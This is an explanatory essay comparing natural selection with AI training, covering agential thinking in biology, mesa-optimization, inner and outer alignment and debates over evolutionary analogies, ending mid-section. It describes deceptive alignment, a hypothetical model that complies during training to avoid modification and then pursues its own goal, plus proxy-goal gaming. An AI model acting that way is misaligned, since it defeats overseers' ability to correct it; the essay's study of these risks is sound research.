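# What Training Selects For and What the Trained Model Wants

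## What does it mean to say that evolution, or an organism, wants something?

Biologists often describe natural selection as if it had aims, and they describe animals and plants the same way. People who work on artificial intelligence talk similarly about training, the automated process that shapes an AI system, and about the resulting system. They say that training "wants" a high score, or that the system does. In both fields, one claim is about a process and the other is about its product, and either can be true without the other. Selection can favour whatever helps an organism reproduce and still produce an organism with no thought of reproduction. Similarly, a system that training has pushed towards high scores may or may not have any goal that concerns scores.

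AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, took much of this distinction from evolutionary biology. The LessWrong forum post *Concepts of agency in biology* argues that biologists' insights and mistakes are both worth studying because far more hours of work have gone into biology than into alignment.

### Two ways to talk about a cactus

We can say that selection gave the cactus spines to protect it, or that the cactus grows spines to protect itself. The first description treats selection as a designer, and the second treats the cactus as an agent that looks after its own safety. Neither has a mind, and we can explain the spines literally without mentioning purposes. Some ancestors of the cactus were spinier than others, and plants tended to resemble their parents. Animals ate less of the spinier plants, which therefore left more offspring. Over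 many generations, this process produced the spiny cactus we see today.

Philosophers call this way of talking about aims *agential thinking*. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) describes the standard case as treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal such as survival and reproduction. One of Okasha's examples is the cactus. As Wilson's review of the book interprets it, the plant is the agent, survival is its goal and the spines are its strategy. Okasha calls this type 1 and distinguishes it from type 2, which treats natural selection itself as the agent. The names *organism-as-agent thinking* for type 1 and *selection-as-designer thinking* for type 2 are more descriptive and easier to keep apart. Veit, in *Agential thinking* (2021), complained that nobody had clearly defined the general notion and proposed a definition that covers both types, in which one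 models an entity or a process as making a choice in order to achieve a goal.

Without noticing, writers switch between treating evolution as an agent and treating the organism as one, sometimes within a sentence. The psychologist Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, writes that "Nature builds some organisms to function as feedback control systems that pursue goals". "Nature builds" can only be a figure of speech, but Tomasello seems to mean "pursue goals" more or less literally, since the book is about the psychology of early vertebrates, mammals and apes.

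### Adaptation and inclusive fitness

Whether such figures of speech do harm depends on what they stand for, which is usually a claim about adaptation. Okasha, whom Wilson quotes, defines adaptations as "traits that confer a fitness advantage and have evolved for that reason". Fitness here is roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism is likely to leave. A trait is therefore an adaptation only if it evolved because of its useful effect. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

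Counting an organism's own offspring leaves a puzzle about altruism. Worker bees raise their mother's young and mostly have none themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton solved it in 1964 by pointing out that relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help kin. *Inclusive fitness* is the measure that takes this into account. It adds up an organism's effects on reproduction, its own and its relatives', and weights each effect by relatedness: 1 for the organism itself, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half sibling. In the simplest case selection favours helping when

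*r* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* the cost to the helper, and *r* their relatedness.

The biologist David Queller gives an example in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of that name, with his replies. Queller asks whether selection will favour a gene variant that gives a full sibling one extra offspring and a half sibling three fewer. Weighting each effect by relatedness gives 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4, so it will not. Imagining an agent that tries to maximize its inclusive fitness gives this answer at once, while a proper model of gene frequencies takes much longer. This is agential thinking at its most defensible because, as Queller notes, one can always check the quick answer against the slow one.

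### Which kind of talk misleads

In Big Biology's podcast interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha calls type 1 good in certain cases and type 2 generally bad. He defends treating organisms as agents with examples like the female rat that kills her injured young. A biologist might say she does this because she "knows" they will not survive and does not "want" to waste resources on them. This puts an evolutionary explanation in a form that people grasp easily, and nobody has to believe that the rat knows this. It works as long as the organism's traits serve roughly the same goal, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose.

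The idea of natural selection as a designer goes back to Darwin, who described selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the living world. Darwin dismissed objections by saying this was only a metaphor. Okasha thinks that was cavalier, because the metaphor suggests foresight and selection has none. Selection cannot favour a variant now for its usefulness a thousand generations later, whereas a human designer may accept a bad prototype for the sake of a later version.

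Okasha also has a subtler complaint, that talk of a designer makes the simplest kind of selection look like the normal kind. In the simplest kind, the environment is fixed and the best variant spreads until every organism has it. Real populations seldom meet those conditions, and whether selection maximizes fitness at all is a separate dispute. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that the designer metaphor probably does more harm than good outside the classroom, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who did most to make agential talk respectable, uses the metaphor freely.

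Godfrey-Smith distrusts agential thinking more broadly. In his 2009 book he calls it "something of a trap", useful in places but hard to stop once you start seeing little agents with agendas. He borrows the biologist Richard Francis's phrase *Darwinian paranoia* for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. His main example is describing genes as selfish agents.

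Dennett replied that the phrase was good propaganda but a poor argument. He had expected the book to describe many biologists misled by agential thinking, but he found none. He did find Godfrey-Smith himself writing about "reproductive interests". Dennett was also not bothered that agential talk is partly literal and partly metaphorical. He saw no sharp line in nature between real agents and as-if agents, so he saw no reason to expect one in the vocabulary.

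Godfrey-Smith conceded some of this and narrowed his objection. He wrote that he objected only to the picture of evolution as a contest between underlying agents, not to selection, adaptation or optimality. He gave as an example a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, in which asexual organisms have two genes. Variant A of one gene makes its bearer produce a chemical that neighbours can use, which lowers the bearer's own fitness. Variant B of the other gene does the same by a different chemical pathway. The alternatives, a and b, produce nothing. An organism with both A and B dies because the pathways interfere, so only Ab, aB and the free-riding ab survive. If Ab and aB organisms live next to each other while ab organisms live among their own kind, A and B both spread, although no carrier of A ever helps another carrier of A. Someone who believed that such helping survives only where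 a gene benefits its own copies would find no such benefit here and wrongly predict that the helping dies out.

One can answer that A and B are trading favours. Godfrey-Smith responds that calling them partners adds nothing to the fact that the two kinds live side by side and each benefits from the other. The example shows that the agent picture can yield a false prediction, but the population is invented, so it doesn't show that the picture has misled an actual biologist. Godfrey-Smith concedes that he never tallied the picture's successes and failures in actual research, and neither side has data on how useful it is to working biologists.

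### Why the warbler flew south

Biologists have an older tool for keeping the process apart from the product. In Mayr (1961), *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr asks why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of 25 August. He gives four answers and considers all of them legitimate:

- The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter.
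- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. The screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution, and stays.
- The days had shortened past the point at which the bird's physiology makes it ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air came through with northerly winds on that day, and the drop in temperature set it off.

The day length and the cold air are *proximate* causes, which are part of the mechanism that makes this bird migrate on this night. The winter famine and the genetic constitution are *ultimate* causes, which explain why selection produced this mechanism in warblers. A biologist needs both kinds of explanation because they answer different questions, and "ultimate" here does not mean deeper or more real.

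Mayr thought many heated quarrels in biology came from missing this distinction, and he quotes one. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes legs grow even in the youngest, which cannot live on land. Both explanations can be right, because Loeb had found a trigger for leg growth, while the earlier writers had proposed a reason why frogs have legs.

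Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved in the lineage. Biologists usually classify the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate. Tinbergen's list is more precise, since it separates what migration does for warblers from how warblers came to migrate.

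Some biologists doubt that proximate and ultimate explanations can be separated so cleanly. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) asks whether Mayr's division is still useful. It reports that the division remains widely accepted, with good and bad effects on current debates, including the one over niche construction, the process by which organisms alter their surroundings. For example, a beaver's dam-building is behaviour with a proximate explanation, but the resulting pond helps determine which beavers leave offspring, so the same behaviour is also part of the ultimate explanation of later beavers. The proximate and ultimate questions remain distinct, but their answers can share parts.

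Mayr used the distinction to argue that an individual with a program can act purposefully but a historical process cannot. The bird has its program in its DNA, and Mayr counted a computer as an individual with a program too. Natural selection is a historical process, so he concluded that it "is definitely not" purposive. Yet on the same page he slips into the language of design he was arguing against, writing that natural selection "does its best" to favour programs that increase fitness, and other people are unlikely to avoid such language if he could not.

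### What training does to a model

In machine learning, a *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the function, often many billions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. Together they determine what the model does with any input.

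Training finds them. Engineers first choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. For predicting text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if it gave only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that brings the loss down. A computer works out, for every parameter, how a slight change would affect the loss, and then moves all of them a little way in the direction that lowers it:

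θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the list of slopes of the loss, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times on new examples.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training a language model, in which gradient descent lowers the prediction loss over an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model produces complete outputs, such as an answer or a computer program, and a person, an automatic test or another model gives each one a score, called the *reward*. Training then shifts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The simplest methods multiply the change to the parameters by the reward. This calculation does not require the model to receive the reward as an input or to contain any information about where scores come from.

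The *base optimizer* is the process that searches for a good model, such as gradient descent. The *training objective* (or base objective) is the criterion it applies, such as the loss or the expected reward. Natural selection is the biological counterpart of the base optimizer, but the comparison is loose. Selection works on a population whose members leave more or fewer offspring, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of parameters. Training also has engineers behind it, who want things in the ordinary sense. "They built it to be helpful" may be a true report of what those engineers intended, but it doesn't describe gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss whether or not the loss captures what the engineers had in mind.

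### Selected for, as-if goal, represented goal

"It wants X", of an organism or a model, can express any of three claims.

- **Selected for.** The process kept or strengthened a trait because of a certain effect. This is a claim about history, and it belongs with ultimate explanations.
- **As-if goal** (or behavioural objective). This is the goal that best summarizes what the system does, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. The evidence is behaviour, preferably in circumstances varied enough to tell one candidate goal from another.
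- **Represented goal.** The system contains some encoding of the goal, and that encoding helps to cause its choices. This is part of a proximate explanation. Behaviour can support it, but the claim is about what goes on inside.

Okasha reserves literal goal-talk for the last of these. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen has an as-if goal, and for him, saying that it wants the oxygen is rather like saying that a suitcase doesn't want to close. It is unsettled which animals have represented goals. Okasha mentions that researchers in animal cognition still disagree about crows and their relatives, and he suggests asking, for each species, whether a psychological explanation helps explain anything that the known mechanism doesn't.

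Selection favoured spines in cacti because they kept animals off. In the desert, it is fair to say that a cactus behaves as if it were protecting itself. That description fits less well on a windowsill, where the cactus still grows spines even though nothing will try to eat it. The plant contains genes and growing tissue, but no representation of herbivores or of safety.

A parent gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby. Selection presumably favoured responding to crying because infants whose parents did so survived more often and passed on their parents' genes. Someone who watched the household for a month would say the parent acts to keep the child alive and well. The parent may be thinking of the child's welfare, or may only want the noise to stop so that everyone can sleep. The parent is very unlikely to be thinking about copying genes, and adoptive parents, who are usually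 unrelated to the child, get up too.

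## How does the theory of mesa-optimization carry this distinction over to machine learning?

Most of the vocabulary that alignment researchers use to distinguish training from the trained system comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They separate a system's *purpose*, which is what it was optimized to do, from its *goal*, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but many do not have a goal.

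### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent counts, because it searches through parameter settings for ones with a lower loss. So does a route planner, which compares routes to find a short one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search; its designer did. Most image classifiers are like the cap. Training searched for parameters that produce few errors, and the finished classifier turns a picture into a label without searching.

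In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan used the bottle cap, an example he credits to Abram Demski, to argue against defining optimization only by results. Under one such definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. The cap meets this definition. Filan added the example of his liver because someone might object that a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. A liver is complicated, and without one he would be dead and earning nothing. His liver therefore raises his bank balance enormously, but nobody would say it is optimizing that balance.

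Filan concluded that a good definition of an optimizer has to refer to what happens inside the system, and he later wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that their definition is neither general nor precise enough to settle every case. Researchers also struggle to interpret what happens inside neural networks, so it can be hard to tell whether a particular model is an optimizer.

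### Two optimizers and three objectives

A neural network could itself learn to search. For example, a network trained on a game might learn to predict the results of several moves and choose the one with the best predicted result. Gradient descent, which produced the network, is then called the base optimizer, and a network that runs this kind of search is called a *mesa-optimizer*. The name comes from a Greek word for "below" and was formed as the opposite of "meta". It refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

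With two optimizers there are two objectives, and Hubinger and colleagues add a third to describe behaviour:

- The **base objective** is the training objective.
- The **mesa-objective** is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer applies in its own search. Programmers don't write it. It is whatever objective training arrived at that led to good scores.
- The **behavioral objective** is the paper's name for the as-if goal. Formally, it is what perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

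Even a brick has a behavioral objective, because one can always define a reward that gives 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. This objective is uninformative because it only restates the brick's behavior. A behavioral objective is informative when it is much shorter than a list of the system's actions and predicts what the system will do in new situations.

The relation between the base objective and the mesa-objective takes two lines to write:

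θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and E is the average over the situations that come up. The lower line means a network with parameters θ follows whichever policy does best by its own mesa-objective. The upper line means training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the lower line, so it affects the training score only through what the network does. Two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave the same throughout training.

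The formula is an idealization, since real networks don't find perfect policies and gradient descent doesn't find perfect parameters. But it shows why the base objective doesn't directly determine what the finished model does. After training, the model's actions depend on its parameters and its input. If the model is a mesa-optimizer, its actions depend on the mesa-objective that those parameters encode.

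### Inner and outer alignment

Alignment can now fail in two places. The *outer alignment* problem is to get the base objective to match what the programmers intend, and the *inner alignment* problem is to get the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that scores well in training because it wants to sweep dusty floors as much as possible. Sweeping leaves the floors clean, so the base optimizer does not change this goal. After training, the robot finds that it can scatter the dust again, and does so to sweep more. If the engineers had rewarded clean floors, this is a failure of inner alignment. If they had carelessly rewarded each act of sweeping, the same behaviour is a failure of outer alignment, because the robot is doing what the reward favoured.

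A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as in training. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data, as with an agent that was meant to find doors but learned to head for red things because every door in its training mazes was red. The worry is that a pseudo-aligned system's abilities may carry over to a new setting when its objective doesn't, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing.

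Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into three kinds by cause. In *proxy alignment*, the model has learned to value something that correlated with the base objective in training. The sweeping robot is one case, and another is a robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. *Approximate alignment* occurs when the network can't represent the base objective exactly. In *suboptimality alignment*, the model does well because it makes a mistake. For example, a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist might clean because it believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It would stop cleaning once it learned otherwise.

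*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes *deceptive alignment* as an especially dangerous form of pseudo-alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective knows what training rewards and goes along with it to avoid being changed. In the paper's example, a system performs a task five times, with training only in the first two runs. Training rewards going to corner A, but the system wants to reach corner B as often as it can over all five runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. It can instead go to A in the first two runs, keep its objective, and go to B in the remaining three. Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across parameter updates, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

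### Why training might produce a searcher

None of this matters much if training never produces mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues give a small model of when it might. Suppose a network must cope with *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining candidates in half. It can use them to tune the network's responses directly, but then it has to spread them over all the situations. Or it can build a search procedure into the network that supplies *x* bits afresh in every situation, at a one-time cost of *f*(*x*). Each situation then gets

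(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The paper does not specify *f*. If every bit of search takes ten bits to build, one more bit of search adds 1 to this total and subtracts 10/*N*. The total therefore falls by 1 with five situations and rises by 0.99 with a thousand. The more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of building something that can work out an answer on the spot.

A search procedure can also be shorter than the list of responses it replaces. For a big enough maze, a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of the turns through that one. Training tends to favour simple solutions, which would make search more likely. But search takes time, which counts against it. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, so it could fail to reach a good search procedure if partial versions perform badly.

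*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes its formula as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The paper expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn to search.

### What evolution contributes to the argument

Humans are the paper's main example of mesa-optimizers. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Most organisms respond with heuristics that selection has already tuned, and Hubinger and colleagues give plants as an example. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which is how people came to build computers. But people don't generally care how common their gene variants are, and some decide not to have children.

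Several of the later arguments also use examples from evolution. Plants illustrate the formula above, since selection is divided among many possible environments and can give a plant only simple responses. Humans illustrate why a proxy might be easier to pursue than the base objective. Food, company and pain are easy to detect, and in ancestral conditions they were good guides to survival and reproduction. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It would also need an inborn model of DNA, because early humans couldn't have discovered DNA from anything they could see or touch.

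In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it is unlikely to survive intense scrutiny. One case is enough to show that a process that selects by one criterion can produce creatures that search by another, but it is little evidence of how often this happens or whether gradient descent does the same. For that the paper relies on its arguments about variety, simplicity and easily computed proxies, which apply to base optimizers in general. These arguments would still make sense without evolution, but they would lose their only large-scale real-world example.

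In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues discard the older term "optimization daemons" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations, though they keep humans as the example. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* defines them as optimizers that result from heavy optimization pressure on a different system, and counts humans as daemons of natural selection.

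### Which kind of agential thinking the framework uses

The paper's terms fairly closely match the distinction between what a process selects for, what its product acts as if it were pursuing, and what goal the product represents.

| | Selected for | As-if goal | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The paper's term** | Base objective (the "purpose") | Behavioral objective | Mesa-objective (the "goal") |
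| **Bottle cap** | Keeping water in, as its designer wanted | Trivial: behaving like a bottle cap | None |
| **Plant** | Inclusive fitness | Growth and survival, in its usual habitat | None |
| **Human** | Inclusive fitness | Whatever best summarizes the person's behaviour | Food, company, a partner and much else |
| **Trained network** | Low loss or high reward | Whatever best summarizes its behaviour | A mesa-objective if it searches; otherwise perhaps none |

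The last column fits most loosely, because a represented goal counts as a mesa-objective only if the system uses it to search among options. A thermostat stores a target temperature and acts on it, but it doesn't search, so it has no mesa-objective. A network could also encode a goal that steers its choices without any search.

Hubinger and colleagues assign the fitness objective to evolution, which they treat as an optimizer searching for good organisms. This is selection-as-designer thinking. Okasha defends organism-as-agent thinking, in which a biologist who says that the mother rat "knows" her injured young will not survive is treating the rat as if she were pursuing fitness. Applied to people, that thinking would make inclusive fitness the human agent's goal, and Hubinger and colleagues' example depends on denying this. When they write of an "objective function stored in the human brain",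 they are making a literal claim about psychology, not an as-if claim.

This pairing makes evolution and humans look misaligned. A rat can behave as if she were maximizing her fitness while wanting something else, because the first description is shorthand for why her behaviour evolved and the second is about her mind. A conflict appears only if we credit evolution with an aim and compare that aim with what the animal wants. Okasha's defence of treating organisms as agents therefore doesn't support the paper's comparison, but his objections to treating selection as a designer do apply to it.

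They apply much less to machine learning, where engineers write down a loss and a computer works out at every step how to reduce it. "Gradient descent optimizes the loss" is therefore close to a literal description, whereas "evolution optimizes fitness" needs a lot of explanation. Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, since it only follows the slope at the current parameters, but on the whole the designer metaphor suits training better than it suits evolution.

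People plainly have goals and plan for them, which is enough for the existence proof, but it is a stronger claim that the brain stores one objective function. According to Wilson's account of Okasha's book, human behaviour often appears to violate the norms of rational choice theory, and some choices are intransitive. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea isn't maximizing any single quantity. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

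### A loss that someone wrote down

Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how they work, and each difference weakens some conclusions but not others. One difference is that nothing in nature calculates fitness. Stephen Fowler points out in the LessWrong post *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* that evolution therefore fails the paper's definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Fowler adds that what selection favours can depend on the population. For example, the throat colours of side-blotched lizards seem to shift in a repeating cycle, so selection on them isn't steadily increasing any fixed quantity.

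A commenter replied that two things always differ somehow, and that a difference counts against an analogy only if the argument depends on it. The commenter also gave an example of optimization without a written objective:

y(new) = y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

Repeating this step brings *y* closer to 1/√*x*. If *x* is 4 and *y* starts at 0.4, *y* becomes 0.472, then about 0.498, approaching 0.5. The program never calculates how far off *y* is. Another of the commenter's examples was AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, so the best way to play kept changing as its opponent improved. Fowler lost much of his confidence in the argument, though he still thought the definition needed tweaking.

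The reply works for the existence proof, which needs only a process that favours some effects over others. But without a written objective, people would have to agree on what evolution's goal is before they could say how far humans have strayed from it. Evolution also had no programmers, so it can't illustrate outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

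Dog breeders, unlike evolution, have intentions. The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI trainers resemble breeders, since both choose the environment and decide which behaviour to reward. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, so a selected creature can end up close to what its selectors wanted. This weakens the inference from human evolution that a large mismatch is inevitable in AI, but it doesn't show that the match would hold under very different conditions. For example, the post imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humans with more devoted owners.

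### Genomes and weights

Natural selection relies on random mutation, while gradient descent follows the calculated slope of the loss, but this difference may matter less than it seems. If small random mutations to a network survive with a probability that depends on how they change the loss, the network drifts, on average, in the direction gradient descent would have taken. A bigger difference is that selection changes genomes, which guide the growth of brains, while gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly.

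Hubinger and colleagues call the genome an *information funnel* because everything that natural selection contributes to a brain has to pass through it. This favours compact designs, such as a general ability to search. They note that deep learning has no such funnel. The fact that natural selection produced brains that search is therefore weaker evidence that gradient descent will produce models that search.

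Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quantify the funnel in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much.

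Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to be less likely than evolution to produce real honesty or friendship. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and that genes for real friendliness were a simple way to look friendly, because a genome is too small to hold complete instructions for faking it. A network can hold an enormous number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent depends less on the simple solution.

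*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* starts from much the same difference and reaches a hopeful conclusion. A genome can't hold a concept as complicated as inclusive fitness, but a language model can explain it very well and can also represent the values its developers want it to have. On this view, training can connect such concepts to the model's motives.

Both arguments depend on a network's capacity, but capacity alone can't settle which is right, because more of it makes both the intended goal and a good imitation of it easier to fit. Capacity does undermine the simple inference that, because evolution couldn't give humans the concept of fitness, training can't give a model the concept of its training objective. But having the concept is different from having the goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *internalizing* the base objective, where the system pursues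 it, from *modeling* it, where the system only knows about it. A model that knows its training objective but has a different goal meets one of the conditions for deceptive alignment.

Gradient descent is also more restricted than selection in that, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, it adjusts the numbers in a fixed set of operations, whereas selection can try out whole new ways of building an organism. Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 steps in sequence before it produces each word or piece of a word, which limits how much searching it can do in that time. Newer reasoning models loosen this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that an ability to store and recall results would favour mesa-optimizers.

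### Learning within a lifetime

Human goals don't come straight from the genome. People spend decades learning, and it isn't obvious which part of machine learning corresponds to that. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code that engineers write, lifetime learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained model. Natural selection then corresponds to the engineers. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares evolution to training, and human learning to what a finished network does with new input. Neither comparison is exact. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points to one reason, which is that engineers often start training from random parameters, while a brain begins with structure that evolution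 may have provided.

The choice affects what we can infer from people in modern cities. In the usual story, evolution trained humans on the savanna and then deployed them in the modern world, where pursuing their goals no longer reliably served fitness. Quintin Pope objects to this in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). People alive today grew up in the modern world rather than on the savanna, and their brains kept learning from rewards and prediction errors there. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as two training runs of the same system in different environments. If that is right, we can infer little from the difference between them about how a model with fixed parameters will behave when its inputs change.

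Pope uses the same mismatch to argue against the *sharp left turn*, a predicted sudden leap in AI abilities like the one humans made. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection changes the genome once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope estimates that if culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. In Pope's account, the human leap came when culture began to preserve what people learned, and AI developers don't waste learning on such a scale. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

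Pope goes further and says that human "misalignment" with fitness is no evidence at all about AI. That seems too strong if the only question is whether a selection criterion and the goals of its product can differ, because they differ in humans whichever stage we call training. Pope's objection does show that we can't use humans to estimate how large the difference will be in AI. But the inner alignment problem doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will build general AI and still expects very difficult inner alignment problems.

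Psychologists disagree about how much of the adult mind comes from lifetime learning, and the weight it deserves here depends partly on that dispute. In an answer to the LessWrong question *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role. If they are right that more of the adult mind is inborn, then evolution did more of what training does in a network, and the comparison in Hubinger and colleagues fits better.

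## Does natural selection have an objective that humans fail to share?

Hubinger and colleagues used humans mainly to show that a selection process can produce a creature with a different objective. Other writers draw a stronger conclusion from the same case, which is that we should expect this of AI. Yudkowsky does so in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In outline, the argument is:

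1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
4. Therefore, training an AI on an objective will not produce an AI that pursues that objective.

Yudkowsky states the claim about selection without qualification, saying hominids were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". He also explains why abilities would carry over to new circumstances when goals don't. The process can correct a false belief because it leads to bad predictions, but it has no reason to correct a goal that leads to good results in every training case, however badly that goal would turn out elsewhere. In his account, the break came late, when a burst of technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond, rather than directly after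 the invention of farming.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book, with food as the main example. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. With foods like these, a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a large one.

Whether gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for the argument to work depends on differences such as the one between genomes and weights. But the argument could also fail earlier, if its premises about fitness or people are wrong.

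### What Fisher's theorem says

The claim that selection optimized humans for fitness rests on an idea that biologists dispute. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch quotes textbooks that accept something close to it, including one on life histories that assumes selection maximizes some measure of fitness. But in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch notes that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics, the field that studies how gene frequencies change.

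People who think natural selection has an objective usually cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. On a simple reading, the theorem is that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Suppose that half of an asexual population leaves 3 surviving offspring each and the other half leaves 4. Mean fitness is 3.5. In the next generation, the better reproducers make up 4/7 of the population, so the mean rises to about 3.57. After seven generations, they make up almost 90%. The mean rises faster when the types differ more in fitness, and it seems that the mean can never fall, because a variance is never negative.

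This reading assumes that each type's fitness stays the same. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* shows what happens when it doesn't, by splitting the change in mean fitness into two sums:

d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ (d*pᵢ*/d*t*) *fᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* (d*fᵢ*/d*t*)

Here *pᵢ* is type *i*'s share of the population, *fᵢ* is that type's fitness, measured as a growth rate, and *f̄* is the mean fitness. The sum on the left covers changes in the shares. A type's share grows at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), so this sum equals the variance in fitness. The sum on the right covers changes in each type's fitness and can be negative.

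Fisher's theorem holds exactly for the part that selection contributes, the sum on the left. (In sexual species the relevant variance is the *additive genetic* variance, the part that comes from adding up the effects of separate genes.) Fisher called much of the rest "deterioration of the environment". *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that this includes mutation and changes in how genes relate to fitness, as well as changes in the environment in the ordinary sense. Under the theorem, selection therefore pushes mean fitness upwards, but mean fitness need not rise overall.

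### Bushes that become trees

Sometimes selection itself causes the deterioration. In the LessWrong post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala gives an example from an evolution textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The new trees take the water and nutrients and spread. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, and once the whole population consists of trees, they shade one another.

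Some invented numbers for the seedlings each plant leaves show how this works:

| | Surrounded by bushes | Surrounded by trees |
|---|---|---|
| **A bush leaves** | 10 | 3 |
| **A tree leaves** | 12 | 6 |
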